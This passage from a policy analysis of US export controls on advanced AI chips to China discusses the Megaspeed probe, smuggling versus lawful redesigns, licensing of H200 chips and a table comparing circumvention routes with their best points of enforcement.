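The other large case, involving the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, is slower and less certain. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Epoch AI counts about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips as missing, because the company had imported at least 136,000 and Nvidia could find only about 86,000. The government has announced no charges against Megaspeed, though prosecutors have charged 17 people across six other investigations.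 MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings.

Prosecutors don't always have to prove that a chip reached China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance confirming that sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still need a licence. An exporter who knowingly ships chips without a licence to such a subsidiary in Malaysia has broken the rule even if the chips never leave Malaysia.

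Some cases are small and easy to find. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes had bought over seven months. Investigating such purchases makes sense if the buyer works on weapons, but it is a poor use of time if the aim is to limit China's total computing power.

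### Did the 2023 rule replace redesigns with smuggling?

Some advocates of hardware guarantees (security features built into chips) argue that the October 2023 update largely replaced lawful circumvention with smuggling. Both the timing and the incentives support this view. Allen told a House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before the update, and that industry sources had described large H100 operations by early 2024. Reporters later interviewed people in eight networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Before the update, a Chinese company could lawfully buy an H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed, so it had little to gain by smuggling an H100.

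But lawful redesigns continued. Epoch AI estimates that about one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024. If all were H20s, they were equivalent to about 150,000 H100s, close to Epoch's later estimate that the equivalent of 159,000 were smuggled that year. In 2025 smuggling tripled to about 480,000, while lawful sales collapsed after the April letter on the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of chips were smuggled in the three months when the H20 was unavailable.

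The claim is therefore about half right. The 2023 rule made smuggling worthwhile for companies that wanted the best training chips, and the 2025 letter probably increased the incentive. For running finished models, Chinese companies kept buying lawful chips in huge numbers. Other Chinese companies rented computing power. National Law Review notes that as Chinese demand for shipped chips fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, and that renting out their computing power to Chinese companies appeared to be legal.

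### Broader limits and their cost

Lowering the thresholds would stop more redesigns but also catch more ordinary products. If BIS halved the 4,800 limit for chips that are not for data centres, the new limit would cover Nvidia's RTX 4080 and RTX 5080 gaming cards, which score about 3,100 and 3,600. Exporters would then need licences or exceptions to send them to gamers in dozens of countries.

The lost sales would also be large compared with the computing power denied, whereas stopping smugglers blocks very little lawful trade. China bought almost $18 billion of H20s, by Epoch AI's count, for the equivalent of roughly 220,000 H100s. Blocking those sales would have cost about $80,000 of lawful trade for each H100 equivalent kept out of China. For inference, where an H20 is about as good as an H100, the cost would have been nearer $12,000 per H100 equivalent.

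Companies and trade groups have argued since 2022 that such losses weaken American firms and help Chinese ones. Commenters told BIS that Chinese revenue pays for American research and that the controls had significantly boosted Chinese suppliers. BIS accepted that Chinese companies might fill the gaps, but replied that it was targeting key items China could not yet make. The Trump administration later took a view closer to the companies'. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said easier licensing of the H200 was necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

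The market figures give this argument some support. According to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026), Chinese makers held 41% of China's AI accelerator server market in 2025, and Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from roughly 95% in 2022. The article is on a small news site and should not carry much weight alone, but nobody disputes the direction of the change.

Loosening the controls might not reverse the trend. Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025 and H200 sales that December, and both times Chinese officials discouraged purchases. This suggests that Beijing's policy now limits Nvidia's sales as much as Washington's does. Advocates of loosening can answer that the controls persuaded Beijing to adopt that policy, which is plausible but hard to test. But Chinese makers have also been short of good dies and memory, so a larger market alone would not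 let them make many more chips soon.

The strongest advocates of tighter controls now criticise the licences. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the approved chips went to companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military firms. His figure matches the list of buyers, in which Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the 879,000 approved chips. Mills also reports that BIS approved H200s for a company whose Beijing office appeared vacant. Commerce defends its process as a case-by-case review with added security requirements.

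McGuire's argument about volume is the stronger one. If all the approved chips arrived, they would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025, and Tencent's 150,000 alone would have about two-thirds of the combined arithmetic capacity of all H20s sold. It makes little sense to lower the threshold for gaming cards while approving chips on that scale. Tighter limits on memory bandwidth or the number of chips sold would do more good, because bandwidth made the H20 valuable and gaming cards were worth buying in the millions.

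### Where to intervene

BIS would gain most from checking large orders before shipment and checking the customers of foreign data centres, because volumes are greatest there and American suppliers have some leverage. Foundry checks deserve nearly the same priority, because one false customer obtained more computing power than any smuggling ring that prosecutors have described. Dealing with restored chips takes modest work from designers and laboratories before the sale and almost no investigators afterwards.

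| Route | Performance gained | Cost to the buyer | Ease of detection | Documented cases | Best point of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign below the line (lawful) | H20: 15% of an H100 in arithmetic, about 100% in generating text | About $12,000 per H20 | Easy, since the maker advertises it | About 1.5 million H20s | Designer, through the threshold or a notice |
| Linking many weaker chips | Adds up, with losses in training | About $84,000 to match one H100 | Hard inside China | Tencent's Hunyuan-Large | Exporter, through a cap on quantity |
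| Raising a clock | Usually 10–20% | Extra power and cooling | Very hard | No data-centre case known | Designer |
| Re-enabling disabled units | H20: up to 6.7 times | Very high in a laboratory, almost nothing with a shared flaw | Very hard | No H20 case known; older consumer chips | Designer, with a laboratory test |
| Packaging dies that each pass alone | Adds up with each die | Design and packaging | Moderate, from transistor counts | None known | Foundry and packager |
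| Misleading a foundry | A full-speed chip | Ordinary wafer prices | Hard before a teardown | The dies in Huawei's processors | Foundry |
| Smuggling | A full-speed chip | Often 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, sometimes more | Moderate for large orders | 17 people charged in six investigations | Exporter |
| Renting abroad | A full-speed chip | Market rent | Moderate, from customer records | Chinese leases in Johor | Data centre |
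| Licensed purchase (lawful) | H200: at least equal to an H100 | Market price plus a 25% fee to the US government | Easy, since BIS has the application | 879,000 chips approved | BIS licensing officers |
| Chinese production | Ascend 910C: about 80% of an H100 | Lower yields and more power | Not applicable | Huawei's Ascend processors | Suppliers of dies, memory and equipment |
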